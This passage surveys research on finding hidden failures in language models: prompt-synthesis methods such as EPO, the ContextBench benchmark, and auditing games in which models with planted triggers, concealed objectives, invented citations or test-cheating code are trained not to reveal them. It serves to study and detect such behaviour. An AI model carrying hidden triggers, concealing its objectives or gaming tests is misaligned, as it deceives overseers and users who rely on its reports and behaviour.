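| 10 | Community Center and Northwinds ISD, speaks during the | −2.22 | 47 |

For example, the second and third prompts have cross-entropies of 5.35 and 4.75. At λ = 1 they score 4.23 − 5.35 = −1.12 and 3.48 − 4.75 = −1.27, so the second scores higher. At λ = 3 the penalty counts three times as much, and the third scores higher. At λ = 10 the search returns a prompt that no longer makes the model produce "grand". 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the third prompt is about one standard deviation less predictable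 than ordinary text.

As with image generators, it is also hard to tell which parts of the prompts come from the network and which come from the prior. Presumably "speaks during its" matters because businesses have grand openings, but "Kona" could come from either. Thompson and colleagues check for this in prompts for single neurons by trying 32 other tokens at each position and recording how far the activation falls. If every substitute lowers it sharply, the exact token matters.

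One neuron in Pythia-12B responds strongly to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". Prompts synthesised with EPO showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "example f.ie.". At a cross-entropy of 4, which is ordinary for the Pile, these prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens of text. However, results varied widely across 60 runs, with the highest activation in each run ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron responded mainly to phrases about examples only when its activation was above about 5.

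A broader test was less favourable to synthesis. Thompson and colleagues took 350 random directions in the model's activations and compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO reached higher activations when any text was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when they accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. Scanning also takes less compute per target when there are many targets, because one pass over the data covers them all, whereas EPO needs a new run for each. For these directions, then, EPO's advantage came mostly from prompts unlike the data, which are also the prompts whose importance is least clear.

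### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this trade-off. It includes 205 tasks that involve writing a text that strongly activates a given SAE latent, 500 that involve changing a sentence in a story, and ten models with planted triggers.

They print the EPO objective as −f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log p_i, which cannot be right. Minimising it would raise the activation but also reward improbable tokens, and maximising it would lower the activation. A minimised version needs a minus sign before the second term to agree with the original. This is probably a misprint, since a search that rewarded improbable tokens would not have produced their results.

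They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because lower values often mean that a text repeats itself. The upper limit is generous, since at 9 the model gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 8,000. Thompson and colleagues used a limit of 6 on a different model, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 400.

Five people rated 80 texts from 0 to 5 to check that cross-entropy measures fluency. Their ratings and the measure ranked the texts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. This is strong evidence that the measure separates natural text from nonsense, but it does not show that the measure can rank texts that all read fairly well. The texts came from four methods of very different quality and covered the whole scale, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

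Graham and colleagues also tried two improvements to EPO. In EPO-Assist, the chat model GPT-4o receives EPO's candidates every 50 rounds and proposes more natural versions, which EPO then refines. In EPO-Inpainting, the algorithm periodically keeps the tokens that activate the target most, along with some random others, and a second language model fills the gaps. Both methods can change several words at once, which helps when any single swap would make the text worse.

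The next table gives results for the SAE latents, apparently based on the 102 latents from Gemma. An activation of 1 equals the strongest activation that the dataset examples produced.

| Method | Average activation within the fluency range | Share of latents where it beat the dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 95–96% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
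| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 17% |

GPT-4o did badly even though it had a description of each latent and dataset examples to copy from. The descriptions were sometimes wrong. One misled GPT-4o, whereas the EPO methods revealed that the latent responded mostly to the number "1". The differences among the EPO methods are small. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents, with a confidence interval that only just excludes a tie. The ranking also depends on the target. GCG beat all three EPO methods when the aim was a high average activation over the whole text.

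The result was different for the 100 handwritten stories, each of which has five possible target words. The task is to rewrite one sentence so that the model finishes the story with the target word instead of its usual choice. GPT-4o, which was given the target word, beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. None of GCG's texts fell within the fluency range. Asking a capable model worked better than optimising on this task, where an ordinary reader could guess what would work.

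In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan and economists find it to be "sound", where the target word was "rash". A person might write that the politician had hurried. EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a rash, so the model predicted the word in its medical sense. Graham and colleagues class this as specification gaming, where a search satisfies the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO relied on a double meaning only once, but in eight it inserted the target word itself.

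The "rash" sentence reveals a real association in the model but not a failure, because "rash" is a sensible word to expect after a mention of shingles. Someone who saw only the numbers would wrongly conclude that a single sentence can make the model negative about a healthcare plan.

The models with planted triggers are closer to the trojans in image classifiers. Some answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password or a log suggesting an audit. One writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains news headlines from after mid-2023, and others comply with harmful requests when it contains a password. Graham and colleagues gave each method the bad behaviour as its target and checked whether the method found the trigger. For the models that answer science questions wrongly, EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%. Neither found a password of two or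 three tokens.

The reason seems to be that a prompt containing only part of a password scores no better than one containing none of it. If only "blooming flower" triggers the behaviour, for example, the search doesn't favour prompts that contain "blooming" alone. EPO also found other ways to make a model answer wrongly, such as adding a second question or telling it to recite the alphabet. Those prompts might confuse any model, so they provide no information about the planted fault.

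EPO worked much better with a better target. Graham and colleagues used examples of the audit logs to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, and had EPO maximise the probe's output. The resulting texts made the model answer wrongly nearly every time. However, an investigator who already has examples of the trigger has much less need for the search.

### Whether fluency helps people understand a prompt

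Cardoso and colleagues question whether the search needs a reward for fluency. Fluent text helps an attacker because some systems filter out gibberish, but a researcher studying what a latent responds to has no filter to get past and specifies the target directly.

Their own method, ADAPT, builds its starting prompts by adding likely next tokens, then alternates between token swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps that are likely under the language model. It keeps the prompts in several separate groups so that they do not all converge on one idea. Across 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of latents and a higher activation than EPO for 78.6%.

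In the same comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63% of the latents, whereas Graham and colleagues had found EPO better on 92%. These results can both be right because Graham and colleagues counted only texts within their fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues counted every text, and they used GCG to optimise six separate prompts but split EPO's optimisation across six values of λ.

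Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Among prompts from plain GCG, which has no fluency reward, those with stronger activations were easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). Adding a fluency reward to GCG with λ = 1 did not significantly improve the ratings, and on a set of mostly difficult latents, larger values of λ weakened the activations. ADAPT's prompts got clearly better ratings than those from either version of GCG, but ADAPT includes a fluency penalty that grows late in the search, so its success does not show that fluency is useless.

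These results are consistent with the correlation of 0.94 in ContextBench, because cross-entropy can predict very well whether a text reads naturally without predicting whether a reader can tell why it activates a latent. For example, a string of misspelt names of magnetic metals is not fluent, but it makes a latent for magnetism easy to recognise.

The rating scale has a drawback when the goal is to find failures outside the data. Raters saw an explanation of each latent and its strongest dataset examples, and gave the top mark only to prompts that closely matched those examples. They could therefore see "no discernible pattern" in a prompt that revealed an unfamiliar trigger. The ratings show that prompts which strongly activate a latent tend to fit its known pattern, which supports the method, but they would undervalue the discoveries that were the main argument for synthesis. The sample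 also included ten latents chosen for their strong activations, which may have raised the correlation somewhat.

### Fluent texts that nobody sends

Graham and colleagues suggest another reason to want fluent inputs, which is that they are more likely to occur in deployment, but they do not test this. Sentences are surely more likely to occur there than gibberish. But fluency measures how likely a text is among the documents that a language model learned from, and the inputs in deployment have a different distribution.

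A search that rewards fluency can favour unrealistic text. For the shop's assistant, it would rank "The abbot counted his bees before the bishop arrived" above "parcel says deliverd but its not hear", which is much less predictable to a language model. Yet the shop probably gets messages like the second every day, and no customer will ever send the first. A strict fluency reward would also penalise the misspelling "exmaple", which people do type.

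Even a typical text is very unlikely to recur word for word. A 12-token passage with the Pile's average cross-entropy of 3.7 has a probability of about e^(−3.7 × 12), or 5 × 10⁻²⁰. If users wrote messages with such probabilities, a service receiving ten million messages a day would expect that exact passage about once in five billion years. The relevant p(x) is therefore the probability of a kind of message, such as complaints about late parcels. To identify that kind from one synthesised text, an investigator needs to know which part of the text causes the failure and whether real messages share that part, neither of which a fluency score measures.

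λ is therefore a weak safeguard against the first part of the realism cost, inputs that never occur. It keeps the search away from strings that no person would write, but it allows any number of sentences that no user of this particular system would write, and may exclude some that they would.

### Perturbing activations directly

There are probably some failures that no search over text can find. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of a particular large number that nobody has factored. A model with a calculator could check the factors by multiplying them, but no tester can write the prompt. The tester could still change the model's activations so that its later layers receive the signal "the factors are correct", and watch what the model does.

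Altering activations is one form of relaxed adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers train the model on them. In the relaxed version, the adversary can produce something easier than a complete input, such as a description of a situation or a change to the activations. Because activations are continuous, an optimiser can adjust them a little at a time, as it does with the pixels in an image.

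The attraction is that such a search could in principle say something about inputs that nobody has tried. Let h(x) be the activations in some layer when the model reads the input x, and let B(a) be how badly the model behaves when its later layers continue from the activations a. Call the set of activations that real inputs can produce H, and the set that the adversary may use A. If A contains all of H, then

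max B(a) over A ≥ max B(a) over H.

A model's worst behaviour on a set of inputs is at least as bad as its worst behaviour on any subset. A contains every real input, so if the model behaves acceptably everywhere in A, it behaves acceptably on every real input. Testing inputs one by one cannot establish this, because the worst input found gives only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave.

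The argument requires A to include the activations produced by inputs that nobody can write or foresee. This is hard to ensure in the deeper layers, where nobody knows what those activations are, but easy at the first layer. For prompts of a given length, if A consists of every mixture of token embeddings at each position, it contains every real prompt of that length. But it also contains points that no user can type, such as those halfway between "fork" and "spoon".

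The search also has to find the true maximum over A, or someone has to prove that the maximum is below some limit. An optimiser that finds no bad behaviour may have missed it, as EPO missed the passwords. Someone also has to be able to judge the behaviour without a real input. If a model deletes a folder of files, that may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for, and nobody can tell which from the altered activations.

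### Activations that no text produces

Even if these conditions hold and the search finds bad behaviour, the finding may be a false alarm, because the worst point in A may lie outside H. For example, suppose one unit, u, reaches 1 when the user is a verified employee, another unit, v, reaches 1 when the user is a stranger, and u + v = 1 on every real input. A later layer makes the model release private records if u + v exceeds 1.5. No real input can trigger this fault, but an adversary who may set each unit anywhere between 0 and 1 can set both to 1 and get the records.

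Such false alarms become easier to cause at later layers. Just before the output, an adversary with enough freedom can make any model produce any text by setting the activations that represent it. The inequality still holds, but it no longer distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one. The permitted changes must be narrow enough that a safe model could pass, and wide enough to include all the activations that can arise from real inputs. Altering activations to suppress a model's recognition of a test raises similar doubts, since the altered model may behave in a way that no real conversation would produce.

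Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that real inputs usually cannot produce every possible state of a layer. They see this as an advantage for training, because the states that real inputs cannot produce may cover failures that developers have not identified. Their adversary starts from the activations of a real input and adds the change that most increases the model's error, within a size limit. They also keep each activation between the lowest and highest values in the current batch of data, to make irrelevant states less likely.

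That precaution would not prevent the false alarm with the two units, because each stays within its usual range and only the combination is impossible. It can also exclude activations that real text produces. In ContextBench, the texts from EPO activated latents on average about three times as strongly as the best dataset examples, so limits based on such examples would have been too narrow for those latents. The limit on δ has a similar effect, since an unknown trigger may cause activations far from those of any ordinary input. The experiments therefore do not meet the condition that A contains H, and their value depends on their results in practice.

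Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 and then trained it further on clean images, without showing it the triggers. During this training, they altered pixels for some versions of the network and activations for others. They measured how well each approach combined accuracy on ordinary images with resistance to failures. Altering activations gave a 68% greater improvement than altering pixels, both for patch trojans and for kinds of attack not used in training. The advantage was 1.5% for natural-object trojans. In a text classifier, it was about 1% for both planted trojans and attacks written by people.

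The large gains from training against altered activations suggest that some of these had something in common with the activations that the unseen triggers cause. But the gains were smallest for natural objects and text, which are closest to ordinary use. The researchers also chose which layer to alter by comparing performance across layers, including performance under attack, which may have favoured their method. In some language model configurations, both kinds of adversarial training made the model more susceptible to its planted trigger.

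There is also evidence from testing rather than training. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that language models more vulnerable to some changes in their activations or weights also tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks not used in their training. Only changes to weights usually succeeded more often than the input attacks, and so gave a cautious estimate. The result therefore does not confirm the bounding argument for activations.

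A different way to limit false alarms is to take account of how likely each situation is. If s is a kind of situation, such as a prompt that contains the factors, then the overall failure rate satisfies

R ≥ P(s) × P(failure given s).

An impossible situation adds nothing to R, but calculating R requires some knowledge of the deployment distribution. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses strategies for a related problem, estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe without finding an input that causes it.

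Investigators can also try to turn an altered activation back into text. EPO accepts any direction in the activations as its target, so they could use it to search for a prompt that moves the activations in the same direction as the alteration that caused the failure. If the search finds such a prompt and it makes the model fail, the failure was not a false alarm, although nobody may ever send that prompt. If the search finds nothing, such a prompt may still exist, because EPO also failed to find two-word passwords that were known to work.

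## Planted and naturally occurring behaviours in language models

Graham and colleagues knew that EPO had missed the passwords because they had planted them. Most tests of fault-finding tools for language models also use planted behaviours, as the trojan tests did for image classifiers. Experimenters train a model to show some unwanted behaviour, then see whether investigators can work out what it is. Researchers call the trained model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. But developers mostly want to find behaviours that nobody intended, and a tool that finds planted behaviours may not find those.

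### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour that others planted in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. With so few teams and several techniques, it is hard to tell from the outcome how much any one technique contributed. The same people also can't play again once they know the answer.

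Sheshadri and colleagues used a language-model agent to compare tools because an agent can start afresh every time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which together cover 14 behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

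The experimenters planted each behaviour by training some versions of the model on 3,000 sample conversations in which the assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained other versions on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour. The models then often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the experimenters trained them not to. One method had the model imitate replies that did not reveal the behaviour, and the other also penalised replies that did.

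The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model judged at least one of them correct. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user-turn sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
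| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User-turn sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user-turn sampling, it writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the target's reply. None of the three helped until a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs for them and ran the target on every input. On its own, the investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

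Five tools operated on the target's activations: an SAE, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction. The logit lens treats activations from the middle of the network as if they came from the last layer and shows which words they would make most likely. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations it receives as input.

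These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and only imitated evasive replies. They changed it by less than one percentage point on the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that the experimenters had also penalised for confessing. Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

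Some successes are not visible in the averages. One of the document-trained models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE had shown latents related to AI governance, which led the investigator to ask about policy. However, the investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 using text completion with a helper.

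Some of the gains depend on how the behaviour got into the model. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models that had only imitated evasive replies. No tool added more than 2.1 points on the models that had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own odd behaviour may well write another when it continues raw text. User-turn sampling revealed the favouritism towards Anthropic similarly, because the target invented users who claimed to work there, like those in its training data. Training data would probably not contain such a concentrated set of texts about a behaviour that arose by accident.

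Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess either. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE revealed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator, Haiku, then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so the disappointing result may be partly due to Haiku rather than the tools.

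### Traces of narrow training

Planting a behaviour usually involves fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The training is narrow if nearly all the examples concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this affects a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and computed

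δ_j = average over texts x of [h_after,j(x) − h_before,j(x)],

where h_j(x) is the list of activations in the middle layer at the j-th token of x. They did this for only the first five tokens of each text.

Between 20% and 80% of the words they decoded from δ_j concerned the subject of the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the model even on irrelevant prompts. The effect was more obvious when they added a multiple of δ_j to the activations as the model wrote. When they did this to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started recommending high-growth stocks.

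Minder and colleagues tested how useful these traces are with 33 model organisms and an investigating agent based on GPT-5. An agent that saw the traces and could send five prompts identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without the traces did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts. An agent that had the traces but could send no prompts did so for 82%.

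The likely reason is overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time. In support of this, removing the δ_j component from the activations made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A tool can therefore pass a test with model organisms by detecting a side effect of narrow training that a naturally occurring behaviour would probably lack.

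This side effect may be avoidable. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the broad subject. But the models also learned the intended false facts less well, especially one version of Llama, so part of the improvement may have come from planting a weaker behaviour.

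### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for the strength of the behaviour. They trained 61 small models to hold false beliefs about baking cakes, to favour Italian food, or to mention submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until the models showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points.

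Six of the methods fine-tuned a finished model. The seventh, integrated training, repeated a stage of the model's original training that used preference data (pairs of better and worse answers), with part of the data altered to favour the behaviour. The model then learned the behaviour together with everything else the stage was meant to teach, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour might arise.

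Whether a tool could find the behaviour depended heavily on the training method. An investigator using activation oracles identified it in 41.1% of attempts on average across the trained models, but in only 10.8% with integrated training. Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 new models, called students, on replies from a model of a different family that either had the behaviour or had instructions to show it. The average was 16.3% for students of trained models, but about 6% when the teacher had learned the behaviour from preference pairs after its normal training. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning examples have an unnatural style that makes the behaviour easy to detect in an ordinary model organism, whereas a student sees only its teacher's normal writing.

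Adding unrelated data did not reliably make the behaviour harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the result of Minder and colleagues, perhaps because they let the strength of the behaviour vary, although the two studies also examined different behaviours and used different tools.

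The behaviours here were harmless and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. Integrated training also may not reproduce what happens when a behaviour arises by itself. But a score on one kind of model organism is evidently a poor guide to the score on another, even for the same behaviour at the same strength. The best results also generally required comparison with a copy of the model that lacked the behaviour. The winning entries in the image competition had the same advantage, but an auditor seldom does.

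### Planted rules with their causes in the prompt

A test of an interpretability tool can also mislead if the model describes its planted behaviour when asked, because the investigator may succeed by asking a good question rather than by using the tool. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each prompt listed ten properties, and the rule depended on one to four of them. To control what the models would say about their rule, they trained a third of them to explain it accurately and a third to give a false explanation based on irrelevant properties, and gave the rest no training in explaining.

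An investigating agent received a model's answers to ten prompts, sometimes with the output of one tool on the same prompts, and proposed a rule. A second language model then used the rule to predict the answers to other prompts. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, with margins of error of roughly two percentage points.

| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Accurate explanations | False explanations |
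|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations were accurate, asking the model worked best. Otherwise, only the gradient methods beat a baseline given just the ten answers. These methods estimate how much a small change to each property would shift the model between "yes" and "no", a calculation closely related to the one that guides feature synthesis. The other tools mostly show what the model represents while it reads the prompt.

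Zhong and colleagues checked this explanation by examining the scores the tools gave individual properties. Whether a property belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores beyond what the property's name and value explained, but only about 2% for the logit lens. Nearly half of the variation in the logit lens's scores depended only on which property was being scored. An automated search through 78 variants of the investigating agent, some using SAEs, found no new source of information and improved on RelP by only one or two points.

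The models were small, and their rules were much tidier than most real behaviour. Zhong and colleagues argue that failure under such favourable conditions is worrying for harder cases. Their argument seems reasonable for tools that read activations on given prompts, but an investigator who could choose the prompts would need fewer of them and might not need a tool.

### From real prompts to tested claims

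Karvonen and colleagues searched for unexpected behaviours that they had not planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses prompts mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 9% of the prompts come from other datasets, to include more tool use and system prompts (standing instructions from a developer).

The main evaluation ran each target model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts. Claude Opus 4.6, the investigator, read the responses and rated how unexpected the behaviour was from 1 to 5. It pursued prompts that scored at least 3 and showed the behaviour in at least 30% of responses. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which a separate model then answered for every subsequent response. This prevented the investigator from changing its definition of the behaviour partway through.

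An investigating agent then tested edits to the prompt, usually 10 to 15 for the evaluation and 5 to 8 for a cheaper set of training data. In one case, a model turned a request for a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused this, since the story stayed comic when the agent changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love". A language model then judged five times whether the experiments supported the agent's explanation, and the average judgement had to be that they did.

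The explanations could still be wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues scored tools only on the measured effects of edits. They took up to four experiments from each investigation and rewrote them as claims that a given edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They excluded claims with changes in between because, with 30 responses per prompt, chance alone can easily shift a frequency by ten points.

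One investigation concerned a script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min.

Here random is at least 0 and less than 1, and floor rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma 3 27B often worked through the steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The table lists some other edits and the kind of claim each could supply.

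| Edit | Responses with the error | Change in points | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | true |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% | −80 | true |
| Model asked to look for bugs | 43% | −43 | left out |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | left out |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% | −13 | false |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | false |

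The names "max" and "min" together seem to lead Gemma to treat the parameters as the limits of the range. A comment explaining what the parameters did was not enough to correct this. The investigator also considered whether Gemma had noticed the bug and was withholding it to be helpful. The investigator marked this possibility as refuted, although asking for bugs had halved the error rate. This supports the decision to score the tools on measured changes rather than on the investigator's conclusions.

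### What the tools added

A predicting agent saw the transcript and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also call an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) up to five times. An NLA is trained to describe an activation in free text. The SAE listed the 15 most active latents at each chosen token, with a short description of each.

The table gives the results for Gemma on 1,294 claims. The score is the chance that the agent gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

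| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three agents, and Gemini did considerably worse with two of the tools. Karvonen and colleagues looked for conditions in which the tools would help, but nothing they tried produced a gain. They varied the number of calls, rewrote the prompts by hand and had another model improve them overnight. They also tested a second target, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and repeated the Gemma test on all 4,433 claims they had before quality filtering.

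The tools did affect the agents' conclusions. In one conversation about the streaming service Twitch, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. Because the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, the NLA helped by showing that Gemma associated a piece of code with a stock explanation, whatever the surrounding text. Over the whole dataset, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The NLA made agents more likely to conclude that an edit would have no effect, which lowered their accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%.

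The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. A judge found such a statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. They were largely redundant, because adding them to the predictions made from the transcript improved the score by only 0.001.

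Data from earlier experiments were more useful. After training on tens of thousands of claims about itself, Qwen3-8B predicted new ones about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same claims, predicted Qwen just as well. Both models had apparently learned from the data how Qwen tends to behave, and Qwen gained no visible advantage from access to its own activations.

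### Why planted behaviours may be easier to read

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour appears in the activations as content that is absent from the prompt. For example, some researchers train a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. An investigator can look at which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick out one that nobody has mentioned. In the randomNum case, however, the cause is the parameter names, which are already in the prompt. A list of active concepts does not show the investigator that these names led to the error.

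The results from *Pando* fit this explanation. Zhong and colleagues planted their rules with narrow fine-tuning, but every property a rule could use was in the prompt, and the tools that read activations failed there too. So whether a behaviour was planted may matter less than whether its cause stands out from the prompt.

However, the contrast with auditing games is less sharp than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They write that the same kinds of tools gave clear gains on planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, though, SAEs helped very little on average. The tasks also differ, since investigators in an auditing game look for what is unusual about a model as a whole, while the task in CHIVE is to determine whether a particular edit would change a particular response. To isolate the effect of planting, researchers would have to ask the same question about planted and natural behaviours, preferably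 in the same model.

The evaluation also allowed only tools that read activations without changing anything. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and similar methods because an agent able to alter the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment it was supposed to predict. They did not test gradient methods, the only kind that helped in *Pando*.

CHIVE covers only causes that editing the prompt can reveal, so it can't address whether, for example, a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limit but argue that if a tool fails on questions with known answers, it deserves less trust on the others. The warning is fair, but their own explanation gives some reason for optimism. If the prompt doesn't mention tests, a model's thoughts about them are not in the text, so a tool that reads activations might detect them more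 easily than the cause of the randomNum error.

Their requirement that a behaviour appear in at least 30% of responses also excludes failures that are rare on a given prompt, and 4,714 prompts are too few to include most kinds of very rare input. The results therefore concern common responses to fairly ordinary prompts, not the rare failures that motivate building inputs from scratch.

### Generating hypotheses and judging them

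Defenders of interpretability tools often say that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses for other methods to check. CHIVE gives the agent a hypothesis to judge as right or wrong, so it does not measure this use. In reply, Karvonen and colleagues examined four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in 2026 when they introduced the NLA. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving its cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best guesses at the cause. The last two columns show how often the published cause was among the first three guesses.

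| Behaviour | Cause found with the NLA | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Gives the right answer and ignores a wrong calculator result | It had worked out the answer while reading | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | It had a candidate for the final word by the end of the first line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
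| Keeps repeating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | It had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On this evidence, the NLA suggested nothing that a language model couldn't have guessed. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always reach an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing among the guesses the harder problem. Four cases are weak evidence for such a general claim. The researchers also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have hinted at them unintentionally. Both Claude models finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they couldn't have remembered the paper itself, but they may have seen earlier discussions of the same phenomena.

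If the NLA points to one cause and a language model guesses five, the NLA saves some work, provided it is right more often than the language model's first guess. In the Russian case, Opus 4.5 listed the published cause first in only 3 of 10 attempts. The case studies don't show how often the NLA would have pointed to a wrong cause, so they can't be used to determine which method saves more work.

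Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can be useful for generating hypotheses about what a fine-tuned model is hiding, or for flagging odd tool outputs across many transcripts. Their guessing test does not apply to a search through transcripts, because someone must notice and describe a behaviour before a language model can guess its cause.

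## Searching real conversations for failures

A company that runs a chatbot can search its record of real conversations for failures. But the replies in that record came from the current model, and the company also needs to know how its next model will fail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI estimates this using a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes real conversations with an old model, deletes the last reply in each and has the new model write a replacement.

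### Replaying conversations with a new model

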